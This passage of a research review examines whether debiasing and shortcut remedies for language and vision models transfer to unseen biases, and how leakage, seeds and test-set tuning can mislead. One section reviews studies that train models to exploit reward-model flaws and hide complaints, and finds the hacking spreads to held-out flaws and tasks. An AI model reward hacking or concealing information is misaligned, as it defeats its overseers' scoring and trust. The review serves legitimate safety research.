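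The test on BBQ, the set of questions about social stereotypes, is more demanding because language models learn stereotypes in pre-training. Lamb and colleagues found similar accuracy on the six trained and three held-out biases, whether the instruction was to ignore the stereotype or to answer according to it. They found the same with smaller models, down to 1.5 billion parameters, and with questions that required a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one. Because the instruction names the held-out bias, the result shows only that models can apply a familiar kind of instruction to a new stereotype.

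Focus tuning apparently did little harm to other abilities, but one of the checks was weak. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 30.4% to 29.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Other work on social bias also found that training on one type of bias carried over to others. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on gender bias alone reduced its bias on other social dimensions. In *BiasFreeBench* (2025), DPO on gender data did about as well as DPO on every type of bias, and DPO generalised better than SFT. The researchers suspect that the gender data was of higher quality and implicitly covered other biases, such as those about social class. If it did cover them, some of the biases treated as unseen were already in the training data.

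*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested a detector of biases in models that grade other models' answers. The detector was trained on four types of bias and then tested on three new types without retraining. Performance got worse in five of the nine combinations of model and bias. The paper recommends describing the new bias in the prompt instead, which still requires someone to know about that bias.

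### One trained bias and eight held out

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training in 2024. The model first answers a question normally, reasoning step by step. The researchers then add a suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct, and fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They never name the held-out bias, and they need no correct answers because the target is whatever the model wrote without the suggestion.

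They measured bias as the increase in how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, they counted how often the model changed its answer. The control is a copy of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on its own answers to ordinary prompts:

| Bias | Original | Control | Remedy | Reduction from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 86% |
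| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 66% |
| False earlier answer | 33% | 32% | 25% | 26% |
| Wrongly labelled example | 36% | 28% | 10% | 71% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% | 11% |
| Black squares beside answers | 52% | 34% | 21% | 59% |
| Misleading outcomes of bets | 34% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% | 58% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% | 5% |
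| Average of the eight unseen biases | 43% | 38% | 27% | 37% |

The remedy reduced the trained bias by 86% on new question sets and reduced new biases, tested mostly on those same sets, by 37%. Dividing 37 by 86 gives a transfer score of 0.43. Measured against the control instead of the original model, the reductions are 81% for the trained bias and 29% for new ones, for a transfer score of 0.36. The control matters most for the black squares, where ordinary self-training produced 18 of the 31 points of improvement.

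The reductions varied widely between biases. The mean of the eight percentage reductions is 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 62% if the biases are treated as a random sample. Similarity to the trained bias does not explain the variation. The false earlier answer and the wrongly labelled example both present a particular option as correct, much as a suggestion does, but the reductions were 26% and 71% respectively.

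Chua and colleagues offer explanations for the two weakest results. An argument may lead the model to copy faulty reasoning, whereas most of the other cues anchor it to an option. Answer order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

Varying the wording in training helped a great deal. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, a negated version, and several positions in the prompt. Training with a single wording reduced unseen biases by only 20% on average, so the method would have looked much less general if they had tested only that version.

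*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduced a method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with the same set of biases, it reduced the held-out biases at least as much as the 2024 method did. It does not constrain the rest of the response, so the models remained more likely to mention the cue in their reasoning.

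### Four versions of the remedy on the same data

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared the 2024 method and rate matching with two methods that work on the model's internals. One makes the model's activations similar with and without the cue, and the other does the same for its attention patterns. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to resist suggested answers on 1,213 questions, always placing the suggestion before the question. They then tested the models on different questions, with the suggestion and five other types of cue.

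The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer that had been correct without it. The transfer scores follow from these rates:

| Model and remedy | Trained cue | Five unseen cues | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 54.6% | |
| Gemma, 2024 method | 11.6% | 42.1% | 0.30 |
| Gemma, activations | 24.1% | 47.9% | 0.24 |
| Gemma, attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 0.23 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 0.59 |
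| Llama, original | 55.5% | 42.1% | |
| Llama, 2024 method | 35.0% | 42.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama, activations | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.39 |
| Llama, attention | 27.4% | 34.8% | 0.34 |
| Llama, rate matching | 4.2% | 18.8% | 0.60 |

Even these scores overstate how well the remedies transfer to the unseen cues, because two thirds of the test items for the trained cue had it in a position that did not occur in training. When the suggestion came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of its effect, and transfer would be lower if measured against that figure.

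The 2024 method's average of zero on Llama combines opposite effects. Training reduced the effect of a false earlier answer from 75% to 58% but increased the effect of an argument for a wrong answer from 51% to 74%. On Gemma, the effect of the argument rose from 74% to 82%. A method that reduces one unseen bias and increases another can therefore look harmless if a paper reports only the mean.

Rate matching on Gemma has a different problem. After training, the model answered D to 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that prefers D is less likely to switch to B when someone suggests it. When the researchers gave the original model a similar preference for D and used it as the baseline, rate matching did only slightly better than the 2024 method on unseen cues. On Llama, it still did clearly better after the same adjustment.

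These results do not refute those of Chua and colleagues, because Gupta and colleagues used smaller models that answered with a single letter instead of reasoning first, and they kept the suggestion in one position. When they varied its position, the 2024 method also worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt, although on Llama varying the position halved the method's effect on suggestions at the beginning.

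### Whether models still use helpful cues

A user who suggests an answer may know the subject, so a model that disregards every suggestion loses information. The tests by Chua and colleagues could not detect this loss because the cue always pointed to a wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without help, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before consistency training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half of the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by about the same amount. The drop for right suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The models had therefore stopped using many helpful cues, which is why Gupta and colleagues deny in their title that consistency training teaches "cue selectivity".

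The researchers planned to call a remedy selective if it reduced the use of right cues at most half as much as the use of wrong ones. In a broader comparison over several cue positions, seven of the eight combinations of model and method reduced the use of right cues 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the use of wrong ones. The eighth, the 2024 method on Llama, hardly reduced the use of wrong cues. This comparison was exploratory, but the researchers had also predicted in writing that every method would reduce the use of right cues, and every method did so in every training run.

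This standard is demanding because a model that cannot answer a question must still recognise the right answer when somebody suggests it, and follow only that suggestion. The original models could do this to some extent, since they followed right suggestions more often than wrong ones. But the remedies do not train a model to keep doing so. They train it to match its behaviour without the cue, even when that behaviour is wrong. For Gemma, the training target disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 training questions where the suggestion was right.

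The researchers tried to correct this by changing the 2024 method's targets. When a target was wrong, one version replaced it with the right answer if the suggestion was right, and dropped the question if the suggestion was wrong too. Gemma then kept more of its use of right cues but resisted wrong ones less, so taking correctness into account mostly weakened the method's effect.

After training, the researchers reset the few attention heads that different cues share, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The remedies seem to reduce the influence of the shared heads without removing it, which could be why they transfer somewhat to unseen cues and also weaken right cues along with wrong ones.

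### Training on a cue that is right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers instead of consistent ones. They trained the models on two-option multiple-choice questions with an added claim such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right half the time, so a model could not get more reward by always following or always opposing it. Models got a bonus for answering correctly when the claim was wrong, but none for agreeing with a correct claim.

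The unseen cues were appeals to authority, irrelevant information, and the order of the options. In tests on new subjects, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The separate scores for right and wrong cues come from 246 validation questions on the training subjects:

| Cue | Before: right cue | Before: wrong cue | After: right cue | After: wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
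| Majority opinion (trained) | 71.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 68.7% |
| Authority | 69.5% | 60.5% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 81.7% | 73.9% |

Accuracy rose with both right and wrong cues, so the models avoided the drawback that Gupta and colleagues found with consistency training. But part of the gain came from learning the task, since accuracy without any cue rose from 66.2% to 80.8%. The shortcut gap fell from 33 to 8 points for irrelevant information, but rose from 8 to 10 for majority opinion and from 9 to 15 for authority. With so few questions, those two increases could be chance, but the larger model still shows no reduction in its reliance on the cue the researchers trained against.

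The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did better by this measure. Its gap fell from 8 to 4 points for majority opinion, from about 9 to 0 for authority, and from about 9 to 1 for irrelevant information. The remedy may have worked better on that model, but a larger test set would be needed to confirm this.

### SpuriVerse and the cost on ordinary images

Most of these studies train on only one cue. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) could train on many because their benchmark of questions about images contains 124 spurious correlations. In one example, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing.

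In one study, researchers started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong and used a model and human reviewers to find errors caused by misleading features. For each candidate correlation, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, and kept the correlation if adding the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models. They then split the benchmark by correlation, using 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no tested correlation was in the training data.

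The table gives accuracy on real images with unseen misleading features, and on ordinary images from the same source benchmarks:

| Training images | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real, misleading | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
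| Generated, misleading | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen correlations, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14 points for Qwen. Adding ordinary images to the training set recovered about half of those losses but reduced the gain on the unseen correlations.

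Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions, and lost accuracy when training discouraged those shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every misleading training image, the conspicuous feature points to a wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid the answer that fits that feature. This rule would work on unseen misleading images but fail on ordinary ones, where the conspicuous feature usually points to the right answer.

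The mixed training set makes this rule less reliable, and the ordinary scores improved, as expected if the models had learned the rule. But differences between generated and real images could also explain some of the loss. Testing the models on generated images in which the conspicuous feature indicated the right answer would help distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by making their training cue correct half the time.

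A general warning in the prompt also improved accuracy, but by much less than training did. When the researchers asked Qwen to describe potentially misleading features and answer without relying on them, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.6% on real misleading images and from 70.2% to 72.2% on ordinary images. The warning did not name the feature, so this result counts as strictly held-out.

About 70% of the 124 unseen correlations fall into two categories, objects that often occur together and objects that dominate the image. With a random split, most test correlations therefore resemble some in the training set. Holding out a whole category would be a stricter test.

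### Whether exploitation spreads to unseen flaws

Researchers can also reverse the experiment, so that transfer is the harmful outcome. They train a model to exploit some flaws in its scoring and test whether it exploits others. Exploiting such flaws is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a held-out test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 errors in reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score another model's responses. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense.

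The researchers first trained Haiku on generated articles, memos and papers that described all 52 errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using example responses followed by reinforcement learning. They removed example responses to which any of the other five errors could have applied, and left those five out of the simulated reward.

The researchers scored each error by dividing the number of responses that exploited it by the number in which it could have applied. After the first stage, these rates were similar to those of the original model. During the second stage, they rose substantially for the five held-out errors as well as the 47 trained ones. Two other ways of choosing the held-out errors gave similar results. The rates were much lower when the researchers left out the documents, so transfer depended on what the model had read about the errors.

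They also tested errors that the model had not read about in training. They gave it several news articles, one of which described a new preference of reward models, such as for code blocks, and asked about an unrelated article. As a control, they attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The trained model became more likely to adopt the preference when the article attributed it to reward models, so training had not merely made the model more suggestible.

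The documents had described each held-out error and connected it to high scores, so the errors were unseen only in the sense that training never rewarded the model for exploiting them. This is like telling a model that overlap and genre both predict the label, then training it to use overlap.

A replication on Llama 3.3 70B showed that it is hard to keep an error out of training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the same documents and held out five of 51 errors. They removed every training example that a model-based classifier flagged as one where a held-out error could apply or had been exploited. They then trained one model with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses and another with SFT on the high-scoring responses alone.

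DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out errors. SFT increased exploitation of the trained errors but decreased it for the held-out ones, compared with the model that had only read the documents. The researchers suggest that their filter caused the decrease. If it missed some recipes where chocolate could have been added but wasn't, SFT would teach the model to leave chocolate out. These recipes should affect DPO less, because it learns from the difference between two responses, and usually neither would contain chocolate.

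They did not test this explanation by improving the filter. If it is correct, the SFT data included the "unseen" errors as examples of what not to do, and the poor transfer was partly an artefact of incomplete removal. The replication also found little effect for new preferences described in news articles. Llama favoured reward models' preferences only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The corresponding increase for Haiku was 11 percentage points.

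### Held-out reward-hacking tasks

A test is harder when the task changes as well as the flaw. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) built four training datasets and four test datasets for GPT-3.5. In the training datasets, the model could score highly by agreeing with a user's opinion or false belief, or by choosing the answer that a grader had given the most points. The test tasks included choosing between a proper program and one that only passed the listed tests, and deciding whether an email assistant should hide a complaint about itself.

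The model wrote its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad and gave five answers to each training question. The researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each question and repeated the whole process 15 times. Reward hacking on the test datasets became 2.6 times as frequent on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 points for choosing programs.

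The experiment compares the model with itself before this training, so some of the increase may have come from fine-tuning in general. In a separate experiment with written examples, even training on helpful and honest ones made the model hack more often in most settings. Training on hacking examples raised the hacking rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 compared with the better of two baselines, the original model and one trained on helpful examples.

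Transfer also depended on the training method. The rate for choosing programs rose the most in the first experiment, but fell when the researchers fine-tuned the model on written examples with scratchpad reasoning. With only four test datasets, such a change can noticeably alter the average.

The researchers also tested versions of the tasks where the honest answer scored highest. On average, models trained on hacking examples did worse on these than models trained on helpful examples, because they had partly learned to choose bad answers as well as to pursue a high score. Between 50% and 100% of the training prompts allowed hacking, far more than in ordinary training, so the results are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would spread in practice.

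In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless reward hacking in many tasks. The models went on to hack in new ways.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates a model's ability to find an unseen flaw from its tendency to use it. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable flaw in the code that checks the answers, then fine-tuned models on 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen less than 5%.

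A test with only one of these prompts would have led to a different conclusion about Qwen. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, and it made only a few new types possible. The problem descriptions also contained disguised hints about the flaw, so a model could work out an exploit of a type it had not seen in training.

### What "unseen" meant in each study

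| Study | Used in training | Unseen in the test | What still connected the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, SMNLI | Three genres | Three other genres | Instruction names genre |
| Lamb and colleagues, BBQ | Six social biases | Three other social biases | Instruction names the new bias |
| Chua and colleagues | Suggested answers | Eight other biases, on new questions | Some cues also promote one option |
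| Gupta and colleagues | Suggestions before the question | Five other cue types, on new questions | Shared attention heads |
| Wang and colleagues | Majority opinion | Authority, irrelevant information, option order | Most cues are added text |
| SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues | 70% of the correlations | 20% of the correlations | Same categories, and the feature always misleads |
| Marks and colleagues | Exploiting 47 errors | Exploiting five others | Documents describe all 52 |
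| Sheshadri and colleagues | Exploiting 46 errors | Exploiting five others | Same documents, and perhaps leftover examples |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Four datasets | Four different datasets | A visible way to please or score well |
| EleutherAI | 13 types of exploit | 13 other types | Programming tasks with hints |

Lamb et al. report some of the best transfer, but they give their models the name of the unseen bias. Marks et al. also supply the relevant information, but through documents instead of an instruction. Chua et al., Gupta et al. and Wang et al. withhold both the cue and its name, so their tests are better evidence about shortcuts nobody anticipated. Average transfer scores for consistency training range from 0 to 0.60. Wang et al.'s smaller model reduced its reliance on two unseen cues by more than its reliance on the trained one. The results for their larger model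 show why accuracy alone is not enough to measure transfer.

None of these tests of remedies induced a correlation in the training data to introduce an unseen heuristic. Gupta and colleagues could measure how much a remedy weakened a model's existing response to black squares, but not whether it would stop a model from learning a new link between genre and entailment.

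## Errors that invalidate the comparison and how to catch them

A study can follow every step so far and still reach a wrong conclusion if something besides the induced correlation differs between the training sets or the test splits. Overall accuracy often looks normal when this happens, so the researcher has to check for each error separately.

### Leakage between heuristics

Suppose a researcher develops a remedy for heuristic A, high word overlap, and holds out heuristic B, a short hypothesis. B occurs in 80% of the pairs with A and 20% of the pairs without it, and has no other link to the label. After the researcher selects for 90% predictivity, 90% of the entailments have A, so the share of entailments with B is

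0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%

By the same reasoning, 26% of the non-entailments have B. Because the two labels are equally common, B now predicts entailment 74% of the time, even though nobody selected for it. B was already a shortcut in the data to which the remedy was applied, so it was not an unseen shortcut.

In general, if B occurs in a share b₁ of the pairs with A and b₀ of the others, and labels and A are balanced, then

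predictivity of B = [ρb₁ + (1 − ρ)b₀] / (b₁ + b₀)

where ρ is the predictivity of A. Only the ratio of b₁ to b₀ matters. A phrase found in 8% of the pairs with A and 2% of the others would also become 74% predictive, so rare features leak as much as common ones.

Leakage can also distort the test if B still tends to occur with A in the test set, even when A is independent of the label. For example, a model that always follows A and ignores B could be right on 80% of the pairs where B points to the correct label and 20% of the pairs where it doesn't, giving a 60-point gap for B. If a remedy then stopped the model from using A, both gaps would disappear and the transfer score would be a perfect 1, even though the model had never used B.

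*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) points out that the three heuristics in HANS, a test set generated by McCoy and colleagues, are nested. A hypothesis that is a complete phrase from the premise is also an unbroken stretch of it, and an unbroken stretch contains only words from the premise. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models' scores on the unbroken-stretch pairs correlated with their scores on the other two kinds. It also found that models that avoided the complete-phrase heuristic tended to do worse on ordinary inference, perhaps because they had not learned syntax. A model can therefore score well on a held-out heuristic because it fails to recognise the feature the heuristic relies on.

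Selection changes the label odds for a special case of the shortcut by the same factor as for the shortcut itself. In the running example, the researcher keeps 90% of the available high-overlap entailments but only 20% of the high-overlap non-entailments. This multiplies the odds of entailment by 4.5 for any feature that occurs only in high-overlap pairs.

The control is a table of every heuristic's predictivity in the final training split. For the running example, with the assumptions about short hypotheses above and those about negation made earlier, it would look like this:

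| Feature and the label it predicts | Whole benchmark | Correlated arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | 67% | 90% | 50% |
| Unbroken stretch, entailment | 67% | 90% | 50% |
| Short hypothesis, entailment | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Negation, non-entailment | 69% | 58% | 75% |

The unbroken-stretch row is based on the assumption that this feature starts out as predictive as high overlap. A full table would also cover pairs without each feature, because a feature's absence can predict a label too.

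If a held-out heuristic predicts the label, the researcher can replace it or report it as partly seen. Balancing it too would shrink both arms to 1,920 pairs, the same limit as for negation. Balancing the test set over every combination of label, A and B prevents the false gap described above.

The table can only include heuristics that somebody has thought of. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a set of digit images with seven spurious features, including background colour and texture. Each feature matched the digit 70% of the time. They gave the remedies labels for one feature at a time and treated the other six as hidden. For nearly every feature, the gap was larger when the feature was hidden than when it was labelled.

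The exception was the digit's position in the image, for which the gap was only 2 to 9 points. The researchers suspected that their network could not detect position, and when they added layers that encode it, the gap rose to between 11 and 26 points. A small gap on a held-out heuristic can therefore come from the network rather than the remedy.

### Changes in topic and difficulty

Like negation, topic can differ between arms of the same size. Suppose travel guides supply 40% of the high-overlap pairs and 10% of the low-overlap ones. They will make up 25% of both arms, but in the correlated arm they will supply 37% of the entailments and 13% of the non-entailments, compared with 25% of each in the control arm. Comparing the arms as a whole would miss this difference, so the table of predictivities should include topic, length and source.

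Selection also changes how many difficult examples the model trains on. The control arm has 1,200 high-overlap non-entailments and the correlated arm has 240. If these pairs are hard, the model trained on the correlated arm may do badly on them simply because it has seen so few.

A third training set can help to separate the effect of having too few conflicting examples from reliance on the shortcut. The researcher takes the correlated arm and discards aligned pairs at random until every cell has 240. The resulting 960 pairs include all the conflicting examples from the correlated arm, but overlap no longer predicts the label. If a model trained on them does better on conflicting test pairs than the model trained on all 4,800, the extra aligned pairs must have hurt performance, and a shortage of conflicting examples cannot be the whole explanation. If it does equally badly, the shortage may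 be the cause.

Some test examples are also harder for everyone. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, measured this using human answers to SQuAD, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is a passage from a given text. They divided the questions by features such as the length of the correct answer and its distance from words that also occur in the question. They then compared accuracy on the two groups, using the distance between the confidence intervals as a cautious estimate of the gap:

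| | Gap by answer length | Gap by distance from question words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.5 points | 8.6 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 10.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Human annotators | 13.6 points | 0.3 points |

People do worse on long answers too, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer begins and ends. So the gap for answer length is not evidence of a shortcut, but the gap for distance probably is.

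One remedy, LearnedMixin, reduced BERT's gap for answer length from 12.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%. Most of the reduction therefore came from lower accuracy on the easier ones. A remedy should reduce the gap to that of the control model or of human annotators, and a gap well below that is a warning sign.

### Near-duplicates across the split

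MNLI's annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. If a researcher puts a random 20% of the pairs from such a benchmark in the test set, 96% of the test pairs will share their premise with at least one pair available for training. Assigning all pairs with the same premise to either training or testing prevents this, as with the mathematics problems earlier.

Near-copies of whole pairs are a particular problem here because selection keeps a different share of each cell. In the correlated arm, the researcher uses 90% and 77% of the available pairs in the two aligned cells but only 15% and 20% in the two conflicting cells, so the model is much more likely to have trained on a copy of an aligned test pair than on a copy of a conflicting one. In the control arm the imbalance is reversed, with 50% and 43% of the aligned pairs used and 75% and 100% of the conflicting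 ones.

Memorised copies would widen the correlated model's gap and narrow the control model's, and the researcher would mistake the difference for uptake of the shortcut. If 10% of the test pairs had a copy in the training pool and both models were otherwise 85% accurate, the false uptake would be about 1.6 points, rising to 8 points if half the pairs had a copy.

A search for shared runs of 13 words will find many copies. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used this method to look for benchmark texts in pre-training data. Such a search misses paraphrases and cannot be applied to sentences of fewer than 13 words, which include many hypotheses. For these shorter sentences, the researcher can rank pairs by similarity and read the closest matches. Higher accuracy on test pairs that closely resemble a training pair is a sign that some copies remain.

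### Differences between random seeds

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 100 random seeds. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended this experiment to pre-training by taking five BERT models that differed only in their pre-training seed and fine-tuning each one 20 times on MNLI.

All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data, but the rank correlation between these scores and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). Picking the model with the best MNLI score would therefore have been little better for HANS than picking one at random. Results also differed systematically between the five pre-trained copies, so fine-tuning one public model repeatedly underestimates the variation. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single result of this kind describes one trained model and not the method that produced it.

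These models are old, and larger ones may vary less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. Scores on ordinary benchmarks can also vary considerably. On RTE, a small inference benchmark, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

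Suppose accuracy on conflicting pairs has a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two methods is then:

| Seeds per method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points |
| 5 | 15 points |
| 10 | 9 points |
| 20 | 6 points |

Three seeds are enough to confirm a very large effect but not to compare two good remedies. Reporting only the best of five seeds would overstate the method's accuracy by nearly 12 points on average. Papers should use the same number of seeds for each method.

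### Tuning on the test shift

Most remedies have settings, such as the weight of a penalty. If the researcher picks the settings that give the highest accuracy on a reversed split, the model may learn to invert the heuristic.

Consider a contrarian model that gives the opposite of the answer predicted by overlap on a random 40% of pairs, and otherwise judges entailment with 85% accuracy. It scores 51% on aligned pairs and 91% on conflicting ones:

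| Split | Task model | Contrarian model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 85% | 55% |
| Balanced | 85% | 71% |
| Reversed | 85% | 87% |

A researcher who tuned on the reversed split would prefer the contrarian model. That model's shortcut gap of −40 points would reveal the problem, but only if the paper reported accuracy on aligned pairs.

VQA-CP re-splits a set of questions about images so that the usual training answers are rare in the test set. The benchmark had no official validation set, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) showed that almost everyone therefore used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

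To show how easily a method could exploit this, the researchers built some deliberately useless ones. One ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training for that type of question. Another took an ordinary model and ruled out whatever answer it thought most likely. They tested these methods on VQA-CP's test set and on 8,000 questions held out from its training set:

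| Method | All questions, held out | All questions, test | Yes/no, held out | Yes/no, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7% | 38.8% | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Top answer ruled out | 30.9% | 40.6% | 44.1% | 82.4% |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.4% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Penalty, weight 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| Penalty, weight 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.2% | 83.9% |

The random guesses beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions. The penalty in the last two rows is closer to a real remedy. It discourages the model from answering correctly when the researchers swap in a random image. A weight of 12 gave the best overall test score, but a weight of 5 was better on open-ended questions, which are hard to guess. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from questions where inverting the usual answer works.

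Retraining also concealed the damage. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers commonly retrained it on the original benchmark, where answers are more evenly distributed and there is less skew to invert. The penalty with weight 12 then appeared to lower the score by less than 3 points. When Teney and colleagues instead tested the model already trained on VQA-CP, using questions held out from its training data, the drop was over 10 points. They recommend using one trained model for both the VQA-CP test and the test on ordinary data.

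Information about the test can also leak through extra annotations. Some VQA-CP methods used records of where people looked in an image. The records covered only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happened to be distributed more like the test answers.

Remedies can be sensitive to the data used for tuning even if they don't deliberately exploit it. Shrestha and colleagues varied the weight of each group in the validation score:

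Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Here p_g is the group's share of the training data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group. α = 1 gives accuracy on a matched split, α = 0 weights the groups equally, and α = −1 gives small groups the most weight. For the correlated arm of the running example, α = −1 gives exactly the accuracy on the reversed split. On celebrity portraits, the three remedies that helped the smallest group when tuned on equally weighted groups were also among the most sensitive to α.

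Settings chosen for one heuristic may not suit another. Mikula and colleagues tuned two remedies on the distance between the answer and the question's words, then applied them to five other features. Judged by accuracy on other question-answering datasets, both remedies worked best against the feature they were tuned on. LearnedMixin, one of the two, lowered the score on one of these datasets by 6.4 points when used against that feature and by 9.5 to 21.4 points when used against the others.

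A better procedure is to tune on a validation set that uses other heuristics:

1. Divide the heuristics into three groups, for developing the remedy, choosing its settings and testing it.
2. Build a correlated arm and a control arm for each validation heuristic.
3. Choose settings by accuracy on balanced splits for the validation heuristics, and check aligned and conflicting pairs separately.
4. Fix the settings and the rule for when to stop training, then run the test heuristics once.

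The test heuristics must not leak into the validation data, so the researcher needs the predictivity table for these training sets as well. This procedure also uses up heuristics, which are already scarce. If there are too few, tuning on examples held out from the training distribution is safer than tuning on the test shift, although the chosen settings may leave the shortcut in place.

### Benchmark exposure

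A model that memorised a published benchmark in pre-training can seem to resist a shortcut. Both arms start from the same pre-trained model, so memorisation would reduce the gap in both and could hide that a model had learned the shortcut.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation explains a related puzzle, which is that models can often label inference pairs even after somebody removes all the nouns. They measured how much above-chance performance eight large language models retained:

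R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

When nouns were removed, the models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, for which annotators were asked to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72%. The high figures for MNLI could be due to memorisation or to shortcuts that remain after nouns are removed, such as "not" in the hypothesis.

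Exposure to the benchmark texts in pre-training did not explain the difference. The researchers searched the public pre-training data of an earlier version of one model family and found 21% of the MNLI premises and over 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI. They found few of the longer hypotheses from either benchmark, so the models had probably seen the source texts more often than the benchmark items. They then made 80 comparisons between items whose premise they had found and items whose premise they had not. Seven showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

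A check for memorised words, which hides a word and asks a model to supply it, can mislead if the word also appears elsewhere in the item. In one such check, the model was right 43–70% of the time on tasks with sentence pairs, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When only words that occurred nowhere else in the item were hidden, the rate fell to 23–35%.

The best evidence comes from 368 new items. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. The set has 168 items that followed MNLI's style, 148 that avoided its best-known cues, and 52 that paired sentences from different versions of an article. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the items that avoided those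 cues (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order reversed for all seven models they tested this way.

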